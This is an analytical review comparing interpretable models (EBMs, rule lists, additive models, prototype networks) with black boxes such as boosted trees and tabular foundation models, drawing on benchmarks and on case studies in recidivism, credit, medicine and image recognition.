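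In classification, EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, did badly, and the scores of the rest overlapped heavily. Billa and colleagues also measured properties of each dataset, such as its size and how often a case's nearest neighbour has the opposite outcome. From these they could predict which method would do best for regression but not for classification, so an analyst predicting yes-or-no outcomes has to try several readable forms. The methods that search hardest for small models also took much longer to train.

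The study has no black-box baseline, so it can't show how much accuracy these methods lose. It can only show which interpretable model a black box should have to beat, and on average that is the EBM. The study also counts $k$-nearest neighbours as interpretable, which is doubtful. The method predicts the most common outcome among the most similar past cases, which is easy to describe but hard to follow when similarity depends on 50 columns.

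### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, boosted trees were the leading black boxes on tables. Their strongest rivals now are tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model once, on a very large number of artificial tables. To apply it to a new table, the user gives it the labelled training rows together with a new row, and it predicts the new row's label in one pass, without further fitting.

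*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for TabICLv2, one of the best-known examples. A program draws a random network of causes in which each quantity is a random function of others. It reveals some of the quantities as columns, makes one of them the outcome, and discards the table if the outcome can't be learned from the other columns. The first stage of training alone took 500,000 steps on batches of 64 such tables. TabICLv2 learns which patterns tend to occur in tables, so it needs fewer real cases to recognise one. It is clearly a black box, and the model Cheng and colleagues built on the same design has about 29 million weights.

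*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares TabICLv2 with boosted trees, interpretable models and its own hybrid model on four public collections of classification tasks. The figures are average percentages of test cases predicted correctly.

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
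|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, foundation model | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Hybrid | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |

The EBM was nearly level with CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, on two of the four collections: it was 0.1 points behind on TabArena-Lite and 0.1 ahead on BeyondArena. It trailed CatBoost by 0.9 points on CC-18 and 2.0 on TALENT. It trailed TabICLv2 on all four, by 1.4 to 5.1 points.

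Eisenberg and colleagues capped every training set at 1,600 rows, which suits a foundation model pretrained on artificial tables better than methods that learn only from those rows. They also ran the EBM without pair terms and didn't tune any method across the benchmarks. A tuned EBM with pair terms would probably have scored higher, though a tuned CatBoost might have too.

The experiment also put logistic regression at a disadvantage by coding categories as whole numbers. If teachers are 1, nurses 2 and drivers 3, a linear model has to place nurses exactly halfway between teachers and drivers. Billa and colleagues avoided this by giving each category its own column, and in their classification tasks logistic regression was hard to tell apart from most other methods. Some of the EBM's lead of 4.1 to 7.6 points over logistic regression here is therefore due to the coding.

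The choice of datasets also matters. CC-18 includes a set of handwritten digits stored as 784 columns of pixel values and a set of chess endgames. Both are tables in form, but a single pixel has no meaning on its own, and the chess results have no noise because the position determines them. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked which datasets in earlier collections came from real prediction problems with tabular data. By their criteria, only 9 of the original 72 datasets in CC-18 qualified, and 39 of the 300 in TALENT.

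The gap between TabICLv2 and the EBM is 3.2 points on CC-18 and 5.1 on TALENT, but only 1.5 on the datasets that Erickson and colleagues chose and 1.4 on BeyondArena, which has some of the same authors. This pattern would be expected if part of the gap comes from images and puzzles, for which Rudin never claimed that simple models keep up. The evidence is only suggestive, because the collections differ in other ways too.

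The EBM did worse at predicting amounts than categories. On 119 regression datasets from TALENT, Eisenberg and colleagues measured the typical error as a fraction of the outcome's spread, so always guessing the average would score about 1. TabICLv2 scored 0.48, CatBoost 0.54, the EBM 0.60 and a linear model 0.70.

### A linear rule for every case

The hybrid, TICL³, came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 and beat the best boosted trees on all four collections. The paper describes it as interpretable by design. If that is right, interpretable models have already nearly closed the accuracy gap that foundation models opened.

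To predict loan defaults, for example, the program first runs TabICLv2 on past applicants, holding out a fifth of them at a time. For each applicant, it stores the predicted probability of default and the list of numbers that represents the applicant inside the network. It then fits a single linear rule for all applicants to the predicted probabilities, not the recorded outcomes, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.

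When a new applicant arrives, the program finds the 400 past applicants whose internal representations are most similar to hers. It fits a second linear rule to whatever the first one got wrong about those 400, and adds the two together:

$$s(x^*)=(P+D^*)^\top z^*+b^*$$

Here $z^*$ holds the new applicant's features after rescaling, $P$ holds the weights shared by all applicants, $D^*$ is the correction fitted for her alone, and $b^*$ is the combined constant. The program limits the scores to the range 0 to 1 and rescales them so that the probabilities add up to one. Each feature contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average. If missed payments have a weight of 0.1 and she is two units above the average, they add 0.2 to her score for default.

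She can check this arithmetic, but she can't follow why the program picked those 400 people, and the choice matters a great deal. On ten datasets, the shared rule alone was right in 76.1% of cases, and adding the local correction raised this to 89.9%. The local rule alone was right in 90.2%. Nearly all the gain in accuracy over an ordinary linear model comes from the step that depends on the black box.

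A faster version of the hybrid prepares up to 64 local rules in advance and, for each new case, blends the eight whose anchor cases the network represents as most similar. Its accuracy on CC-18 was within 0.1 points of the main version's. But in 43.8% of the real cases tested, every feature had a weight of zero, which left the explanation blank and the prediction entirely dependent on the constants of the rules that the network had selected. So Eisenberg and colleagues don't offer this version as an equal source of explanations. The main version gave a non-blank explanation in every case on the ten datasets, but it relies on the same kind of selection. They point out that a feature with zero weight can still affect the prediction by changing which neighbours the program retrieves.

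They also tested the explanations on artificial data where they knew which features produced the outcome. In one task, the sign of an eleventh column determined whether the outcome depended on the product of two columns or on the squares of four others. Across four such tasks, they scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its highest-ranked features matched the true ones. The hybrid scored 0.54 on average and an EBM about 0.46. LIME, a method that explains a black box afterwards, scored about 0.71 when applied to TabICLv2. LIME had the advantage of not having to make the prediction itself, but the result still counts against the hybrid, whose selling point is its built-in explanation.

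Like Rudin's bird network, the hybrid is interpretable only in its last step. It is harder to follow in one respect, because its opaque stage also determines the weights. Missed payments may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another who missed the same number. The lender couldn't publish its rule in advance, because the hybrid produces a new one for each applicant.

### TabArena, Elo and improvability

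TabArena, launched by Erickson and colleagues in 2025, is the most careful comparison of models on tabular data so far. They inspected 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51. Each has between 500 and 250,000 training rows, comes from a real prediction problem, and is suited to a random split into training and test cases. They tried each tunable model with its default settings and with 200 random alternatives, allowing up to an hour for each configuration on each training split. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search, so the readable model was not tuned carelessly.

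The 2025 results made trees and neural networks look evenly matched. CatBoost was best when researchers picked the single best settings for each model. The order changed when they ensembled, that is, averaged the predictions of several versions of a model with different settings. TabM, a neural network, then took the lead, followed by LightGBM and another network. Foundation models led on small datasets. The strongest of them, TabPFNv2, could handle no more than 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, which left 33 of the 51 datasets. (Two of the benchmark's authors had helped to build it.)

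TabArena ranks models by Elo, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. Error means 1 minus AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, and other measures for multiple categories and amounts. The ratings are set so that the difference between two of them gives the expected share of wins:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

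The benchmark fixes the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of matches, and a 100-point lead to about 64%.

Improvability measures how far a model's error $e$ could fall if the user switched to the best model for that dataset, whose error is $e_{\text{best}}$:

$$\text{improvability}=100\times\frac{e-e_{\text{best}}}{e}$$

A model with an AUC of 0.90 has an error of 0.10. If the best model reaches 0.92, its error is 0.08 and the first model's improvability is 20%. The leaderboard reports average improvability over all datasets, and lower is better.

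The leaderboard is public and changes as developers submit new models. Cheng and colleagues, whose own model ranked eleventh, published a snapshot from October 2026 with 99 entries. They have a stake in how foundation models compare with each other, but not in how the EBM compares with boosted trees.

| Entry | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression | Improvability, all 51 |
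|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, foundation model (leader) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| TabICLv2, foundation model | 1,561 | 1,571 | 1,688 | 12.5% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

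Foundation models held the first nineteen places. The best boosted-tree entry, LightGBM, was 25th and the best EBM entry was 58th, although many models have two or three entries. Based on the ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and the top-ranked model should beat it on about 98%. The EBM should beat the linear model on about 82%.

The gap between the EBM and boosted trees depends partly on how much the trees are tuned and ensembled. With default settings, the EBM's rating of 1,192 practically tied with LightGBM's 1,184 and XGBoost's 1,209, though CatBoost was already at 1,361. Tuning and ensembling put LightGBM ahead of the EBM, adding 227 points to LightGBM's rating and only 63 to the EBM's.

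Ensembling can also make the EBM less readable. When the outcome is an amount, the average of several EBMs is still an additive model, because their curves can be averaged. When the outcome is yes or no, each EBM uses a non-linear function to convert its total into a probability, and the average of those probabilities no longer splits exactly into curves. The combined model also contains every pair term that any member used, which may be a long list. The most accurate EBM entry is therefore somewhat less readable than the EBM as usually described.

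Improvability gives a better idea of the size of the gaps. If the best model on a typical classification task has an AUC of 0.920, the leaderboard's average improvability on classification would put Kumo-Tabular at about 0.915, LightGBM at 0.901, the EBM at 0.897 and the linear model at 0.882. This translation is rough because some of the tasks have more than two categories and use another measure of error. The EBM trails LightGBM by 0.004 and the leading foundation model by 0.018. The second gap is about as large as the one that *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* considered big enough to justify keeping a black box. Rudin's claim that there is often no significant difference would still look reasonable for classification against the strongest tree models on the 2025 leaderboard, but it is harder to defend against the models of late 2026.

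The new gap may be narrower outside TabArena. TabArena's 51 datasets are public, and a developer who picks the version of a model that scores best on them will end up with an inflated rating. BeyondArena, the larger collection, has 142 datasets in its full form. Many are much bigger, and some require the model to predict later cases from earlier ones or to handle groups it has never seen. On BeyondArena, TabICLv2 was only 20 Elo points ahead of a tuned and ensembled LightGBM, which means winning about 53% of the time, compared with about 70% on TabArena. The leading model was still 279 points ahead of LightGBM, winning about 83% of the time. The BeyondArena snapshot has no entry for the EBM.

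### What a rank leaves out

Elo ignores the size of a win. If model A has a higher AUC than model B by 0.001 on nine of ten datasets, and B has a higher AUC by 0.05 on the tenth, A would lead by about 380 Elo points even though B would have the higher average AUC. Much of the Elo gap between the EBM and LightGBM on classification seems to come from small wins like these, since a 114-point lead corresponds to an average AUC difference of only about 0.004.

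A single average also combines tasks on which the EBM does well with tasks on which it does badly. LightGBM's expected win rate against it is about 66% on TabArena's classification datasets and about 89% on its regression datasets. The second figure is uncertain because there are only 13 regression datasets, but Eisenberg and colleagues found the same weakness on 119 others. Billa and colleagues found the EBM to be among the best readable models for regression. The gap is thus widest on the tasks where the choice of readable model makes the most difference. The TabArena snapshot does not include symbolic regression, which did as well as the EBM in Billa and colleagues' study, or optimal sparse trees or scoring systems, so the best readable model for some of these tables may not have been tried.

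In the snapshot, no EBM or linear model came first on any of the 51 datasets, so a less readable model did at least slightly better on each one. This follows from the harmonic mean of each entry's ranks, an average in which high placings count heavily. The tuned and ensembled EBM has a harmonic mean rank of 42.0. If it had come first on just one dataset, the figure would be no more than about 34, even if it had come last on the other 50. The same reasoning applies to the other EBM entries and the linear models.

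These figures make readable models look worse than they are. The snapshot has dozens of black-box entries and only a handful of readable ones, and the winner on each dataset is whichever entry did best on the test cases, so part of its lead is luck. Even if every model were equally good, different entries would come first on different datasets, and every model would have a positive improvability. Any accuracy gap between the best black box and the best readable model has this bias, which grows as developers submit more black boxes. An analyst who had to choose one black box before seeing the test results would gain less than these figures imply.

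Noise can shrink a measured gap, and Rudin's later claim applies only to noisy outcomes, but neither leaderboard separates noisy tables from clean ones. BeyondArena groups its datasets by size, number of columns, type of feature and how the test cases are chosen. Cheng and colleagues note that the artificial tables used for training exclude problems with a weak signal, and that many real datasets have a weak signal, so their model may do worse on them. If so, the foundation models' lead could be smaller on records of human behaviour than on average, but the published ratings aren't enough to confirm this.

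## Single applications: recidivism, credit, medicine and power grids

An analyst who spends months on one problem can clean its data, build better features and try types of model that a benchmark leaves out. Rudin's confidence in interpretable models comes mostly from such projects.

### Rearrest in Broward County

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's data to find out whether a readable model could predict as well as COMPAS. (Rudin was one of the authors.) Their program, CORELS, produced this rule list for predicting whether police will arrest someone again within two years:

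1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list uses three facts about a person, while COMPAS uses more than 130. On held-out cases, the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%.

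A reader can quickly see the list's faults. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A court might reject the first rule as unfair even if it improves accuracy. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such lists to make policy, because the lists don't account for how harmful each kind of error is and don't identify causes.

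CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest total of training error plus a penalty for each rule. It builds lists one rule at a time and stores the best complete list so far. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per rule and the best list so far has three rules and an error rate of 32%, for a total of 0.35. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of everyone in the data, any list that begins with them must total at least 0.36, because later rules apply only to people the first two didn't cover. CORELS can discard all those lists without examining them. It usually finds the best list in seconds and takes about ten minutes to prove that no better one exists. The proof covers only training error and lists built from the conditions the analyst supplied.

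Angelino and colleagues also report that their lists were as accurate as random forests. This result matters more for the accuracy gap than the comparison with COMPAS. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow it if its owner published it. Matching COMPAS shows that courts gain no accuracy by paying for the secret formula, but only the comparison with random forests tests whether complexity improves accuracy.

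Rudin also argues that entering the 130 factors by hand leads to errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of COMPAS surveys would contain at least one, compared with 3% if there were only three entries. Some typing errors have changed decisions about bail. But one wrong answer in 130 will often barely change a score, whereas a wrong count of prior offences can reverse the list's prediction.

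Two equally accurate models can also make errors about different people. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Rudin notes that age and criminal record are correlated with race in all the datasets she has used, so the rule list may well have the same racial disparity.

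Dressel and Farid (2018) asked 400 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the public COMPAS data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that participants were 62% accurate, compared with 65% for COMPAS. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* describes commentators who cite this result to argue that instruments like COMPAS predict no better than lay people.

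The result also suggests that rearrest is hard for anyone to predict from these records. Untrained people, an expert questionnaire, a three-rule list and a random forest all scored between about 62% and 67%. Age and prior offences seem to provide most of the useful information in the records, and the rest of the outcome depends on events that nobody recorded. This much noise also hides differences between models. The Broward County data therefore support Rudin's claim about noisy outcomes, but they are a poor guide to tasks where some model reaches 90%.

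### The FICO challenge

Fair Isaac, the firm where Hoadley designed his scorecard, is now better known as FICO. In 2018 it ran a public competition using about 10,000 real applications for home equity lines of credit (loans secured on a house). Each application had 23 columns of credit-bureau data, and the outcome was whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. About half did. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it.

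Her group submitted a readable model instead. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. The group first cut each column at several thresholds and assigned points to each cut. One column is an "external risk estimate", which summarises other risk markers and in which lower numbers mean higher risk. An applicant gets 0.768 points for an estimate below 81, another 0.595 below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. Everyone with a recorded estimate also gets −1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 33 therefore scores 1.799, and one with 78 scores −0.326. Because the points for the cuts can't be negative, a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk.

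The columns then form ten groups, such as the length of the credit history, and each group produces its own probability of default. A weighted sum of the ten gives the final probability:

$$r_k=\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{p\in \text{group }k}f_p(x_p)\Big),\qquad r=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k r_k\Big)$$

Here $f_p$ gives the points for column $p$, the $\alpha_k$ are nonnegative weights, the $b$ terms are constants, and $\sigma$ turns a total into a probability, as in a scoring system. Chen and colleagues point out that the model has the form of a small neural network with most of its connections removed. Each group's points pass through $\sigma$ before the final sum, so the model isn't strictly additive. They also fitted a one-layer version, which is additive.

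The table shows the average percentage of held-out applicants that each model classified correctly. "Recoded" means the model received the thresholds described above instead of the original numbers.

| Model | Original columns | Recoded columns |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8 |
| One-layer additive model | – | 73.6 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4 | 73.1 |
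| Logistic regression | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Random forest | 67.9 | 69.7 |

The additive model beat the best black box by 0.6 points, or six applicants in 1,000. Results varied by about two points from one test sample to the next, and Chen and colleagues don't claim a significant difference from XGBoost. The choice of columns mattered more than the choice of model. Recoding raised XGBoost by 2.3 points, logistic regression by 3.2 and the neural network by 4.7. XGBoost's gain is odd because boosted trees choose their own thresholds. They may have overfitted the original columns, in which case more careful tuning would have helped. The team's competition paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), had already applied Rudin's claim about structured data to these columns.

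*AI Explainability 360* (2021), a report on a software toolkit, describes a much shorter rival entry, with two rules of three conditions each. It was 72% accurate, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. Chen and colleagues got 71.1% from the same method. A lender using the short model would thus misclassify two or three more applicants in 100 than one using the best model.

FICO tested each entry's explanations by showing them to data scientists without the model's predictions and asking what the model would predict. Accuracy counted for 70% of the score and speed for 30%. The two rules won first place in this test, and FICO gave Rudin's group a separate recognition award.

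This is the strongest of the cases, because a company that expected black boxes chose the data, and two competing teams came close to the same accuracy ceiling with readable models. But that ceiling is low again. Chen and colleagues think the sample consists of people whose risk is especially hard to predict, and the applicants had already been screened by a rule that FICO didn't disclose. If the screening removed the obvious cases, complex models had little room to do better, and the accuracy gap might be wider among ordinary applicants.

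### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project also tried a rule-learning program, which produced a rule linking a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average. A hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

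The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by removing the asthma column, but couldn't tell what else in the networks needed correcting. They chose logistic regression for use on patients, although on one dataset its AUC was 0.77 against the networks' 0.86.

Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 curves and ten pair terms to another of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. They fitted another additive model to a much larger set of hospital records to predict which patients would return within 30 days of discharge. The table gives the AUC on held-out patients.

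| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model's lead on pneumonia is small. About 470 of the test patients died, so by a standard formula each AUC has an uncertainty of about 0.01, although comparing models on the same patients is somewhat more precise. The table also omits the 1990s neural network, which Caruana and colleagues say beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. Its AUC would therefore have been about 0.86, about the same as the additive model's.

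Logistic regression was at a disadvantage because it used age bands and similar categories that doctors had drawn up. When Caruana and colleagues trained the additive model on the same bands, it lost about 0.01, which was most of its lead over logistic regression. Grouping values into categories hurt accuracy here but helped in the credit data, where the thresholds came from the data.

The additive model also had a curve that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but this time anyone could see it in the graphs. A doctor can delete or redraw that curve without refitting the rest of the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for similar reasons, and the 1990s project had missed both. The graph for heart rate had nothing between 40 and 120 because the records listed normal heart rates as zero.

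Correcting the asthma curve would not raise the AUC and would probably lower it a little. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that treats asthma as protective ranks them correctly. Accuracy on the held-out records measures how well a model predicts death after the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would die without it. Comparing models' accuracy on these records therefore could not have exposed the problem.

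The second dataset is a harder test of readability. The training set held 195,901 patients from 2011 and 2012, and the test set 100,823 patients from 2013, with 3,956 features each. The additive model tied with boosted trees on these later patients, but it has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues argue that fewer than 100 of them usually matter for any one patient and that a doctor can read those in order of importance. That helps explain a single prediction, but a hospital would find it very hard to check all 4,456 terms for another misleading pattern like the one for asthma.

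Some critics of black boxes, such as Babic and Cohen (2023), still expect interpretable models to be less accurate sometimes, in medicine and elsewhere, and think it better to admit this openly. They share Rudin's distrust of explanations added afterwards, which they call "fool's gold". On Caruana's two datasets, the interpretable model was no less accurate than boosted trees, although logistic regression was clearly less accurate on the later one.

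### New York's power grid

Rudin's example of a reversed trade-off comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The team had free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new programme of manhole inspections. These sources were hard to combine, and some records were wrong.

Once the team had settled on a dataset, the algorithms it tried differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading the fitted models, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records arose, and then revising the dataset. Interpretability therefore increased accuracy, and Rudin reports that the most accurate models at the end were sparse ones whose features came from this process.

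She gives no figure for the improvement, so nobody can compare it with the 1%. A black box fitted to the corrected data would probably have improved too, as every model in the credit table did when given better columns. The New York project is good evidence for using a readable model while preparing the data. Whether to use one at the end as well depends on whether the last 1% matters more than being able to follow the predictions.

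### Schools and houses

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared standard models on two public datasets instead of promoting a new model. In the first, a school predicts which of 1,044 Portuguese students will fail, so that it can offer extra tutoring to a quarter of them. In the second, a county in Washington State predicts which of about 21,600 houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors can inspect a quarter of them.

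XGBoost, the best black box, was 89% accurate on both datasets, and logistic regression was 88% accurate. But neither the school nor the county acts on every prediction. An assessor wants to know how many of the houses at the top of the list belong there, which the study measured as precision in the top quarter. For houses, this was 85% with XGBoost and 78% with a decision tree, the best interpretable model. Out of every 1,000 inspections, XGBoost would send assessors to 70 more houses that belong on the list. For students, XGBoost and logistic regression tied at 77%.

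The other two black boxes, including a random forest, scored 77% and 78% on houses, no better than the tree. So the gap is between XGBoost and all the other models. The only readable models tested were a single tree and several linear models, and an additive model might have closed part of the gap. The tie on students is less informative, because two columns contained information from the year being predicted, which made the task easier for every model.

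Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models any better. For each dataset they recruited 168 people who worked in education or real estate. Participants saw a student or a house and guessed the model's output, and in another task they named the model's most important feature. The results showed no significant difference between readable models and black boxes, and participants rated the readable ones as more confusing. Many who saw a tree diagram assumed that the question at the top was the most important, despite instructions to the contrary.

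This conflicts with FICO's test, in which two short rules beat the other entries. But FICO's judges were data scientists, and the rules' six conditions are easier to keep in mind than a whole tree or a linear formula. Bell and colleagues also gave participants a general ranking of features for every model, including the black boxes, which may have been enough to guess outputs. Guessing an output is a different skill from finding a curve that treats asthma as protective. The result still casts some doubt on defining an interpretable model as one that a person can follow, although the participants spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey.

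### Who chose the cases

Advocates of readable models supplied most of these examples. Rudin co-wrote the papers on rearrest and credit and took part in the power-grid work, and some of Caruana's team had developed the additive method they were testing. Rudin complains of selective reporting, but it could also favour readable models, since readers can't know how many applications someone tried and left unpublished because a black box won. Bell and colleagues, who weren't testing a method of their own, found the widest gap between a black box and the best readable model. None of the studies includes a tabular foundation model, the kind of black box that now leads the benchmarks.

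Rudin answers that people most need to follow the reasoning in these decisions. The COMPAS score, for example, leaves out how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a published formula, they could see what was missing and allow for it. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

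This is a good answer for a court or a bank. It doesn't matter to a defendant in Broward County whether readable models lose on most other tasks, as long as one matches the alternatives there. Someone applying her rule would still have to decide what "equally accurate" means. On the housing data, a regulator would find the models practically level in overall accuracy but would find a gap of seven points on the houses assessors would visit.

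The answer doesn't show how common such matches are. Rearrest, loan default and death from pneumonia all happen after the data are recorded, and chance plays a large part in each. A decision can be just as serious when the data already contain the answer, as a scan often does when a radiologist looks for a tumour, but Rudin's clearest successes don't include a case of that kind.

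## Image recognition

The numbers that make up a digital photograph mean little on their own. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, is a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. The 40,000th number may describe part of a beak in one picture and part of a twig in the next, whereas the column for bad past accounts in a credit file describes the same fact about every applicant.

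### Why readable rules fail on pixels

Suppose a linear model labels a picture "bird" when a weighted sum of its pixels' brightness values passes a threshold. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the negative of a black-and-white photograph changes every value $x$ to $1-x$, so the average of the photograph and its negative is a plain grey rectangle. Because the model is linear, its score for the rectangle is the average of its scores for the two pictures. If it labels both the photograph and the negative "bird", it must also label the grey rectangle "bird".

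An additive model can avoid that mistake by replacing the weights with curves, but it can't detect an edge. Two neighbouring pixels form an edge when one is dark and the other is light, which is the parity problem with two features. Adding terms for pairs of pixels would solve this, but a black-and-white picture of this size has 99,904 pairs of neighbours, and detecting edges is still far from recognising a beak. A decision tree six questions deep would use at most six pixels to classify a picture.

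LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) compared a linear model with a neural network on scanned handwritten digits in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. The linear model, fitted to the raw pixels, misread 12% of the test digits, and the neural network misread about 1%. These digits were an easy case for the linear model because the researchers had centred each one, so a given pixel meant roughly the same thing from one image to the next.

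Rudin accepts all this and writes that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". For images, she recommends designs that still use a neural network to extract features but try to make the steps after it readable.

### Comparing parts with stored examples

The bird network she described in 2019 is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues published that year. It divides a photograph into a grid of patches, and its early layers turn each patch into a list of numbers. It also stores prototypes, which are the lists for selected patches of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The score for species $c$ is

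$$s_c(x)=\sum_k w_{ck}\,\max_{u,v}\ \text{sim}\big(z_{uv}(x),\,p_k\big)$$

Here $z_{uv}(x)$ is the list for the patch at position $(u,v)$, $p_k$ is the $k$-th prototype, and $w_{ck}$ is the weight of that prototype for the species. For each prototype, only the best-matching patch counts, and the program can show the user that patch beside the prototype.

Researchers usually test these networks on the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. ProtoPNet correctly identified 79.2% of the test photographs when built on ResNet-50, a standard network. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) gives 84.5% for a plain ResNet-50, so Rudin's "approximately as accurate" here means about five points lower. ProtoPool, a 2022 successor, reached 85.5% with the same type of network, one point above the plain version.

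Two designs from 2026 reportedly match or beat the plain network. ProtoQuant freezes a trained network and replaces only the last step. It builds a codebook of typical patches, then scores a photograph by how strongly each entry appears somewhere in it. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the whole network. It reserves five prototypes for each class and makes the prototypes compete for every patch, so that one patch can't strongly support several of them. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each model classified correctly. All the models start from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network than ResNet-50.

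| Task | Plain network, run by Carretero and colleagues | OPAL | Plain network, as given by Janusz and colleagues | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2 | 85.6 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| Cars | 87.8 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| Dogs | 85.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| Flowers | 95.6 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 97.0 |

OPAL beats its own baseline on all four tasks, but the same plain network trained by Janusz and colleagues beats OPAL on all four. The two teams trained their models differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The plain networks that Carretero and colleagues trained also look weak: their ResNet-50 scored 72.6% on birds, about 12 points below the figure that Janusz and colleagues give, and their largest ConvNeXt did worse than their smallest. Rudin's complaint about carelessly tuned baselines may apply here to the black box, which would make the interpretable model look better than it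 is.

ProtoQuant's results are more convincing because it was compared with stronger baselines. It lost at most 0.8 points on these tasks. It was also tested on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, which most prototype networks can't handle well. There it scored 77.9% against 80.9% for ResNet-50, 82.9% against 84.1% for a large ConvNeXt, and 80.1% against 80.7% for a vision transformer.

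ProtoQuant reaches this accuracy by using many prototypes. Janusz and colleagues suggest about ten per class, which means 2,000 for the birds, and every species can draw on all of them. When they limited each species to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes, accuracy on birds dropped from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training of the reduced model brought it back to 86.1%. As with tabular data, making the model sparser lowers accuracy, but here careful fitting recovers most of the loss.

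An independent re-run gave lower scores for the older designs. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reports 70.2% for ProtoPNet, 67.3% for ProtoPool and 74.0% for PIP-Net, a 2023 design, on the bird photographs. The paper states that its training conditions were not ideal, so these figures mainly show how hard the published ones are to reproduce. It also reports that an average of 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are relevant to a single photograph, which is too many for a person to check, compared with 68 for PIP-Net.

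### Whether the matches look alike to people

A prototype explains a prediction only if the image patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to people. The network compares patches as lists of numbers, and patches with similar lists don't have to look alike. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a prototype that matches the head of a bird in some photographs and the wing in others.

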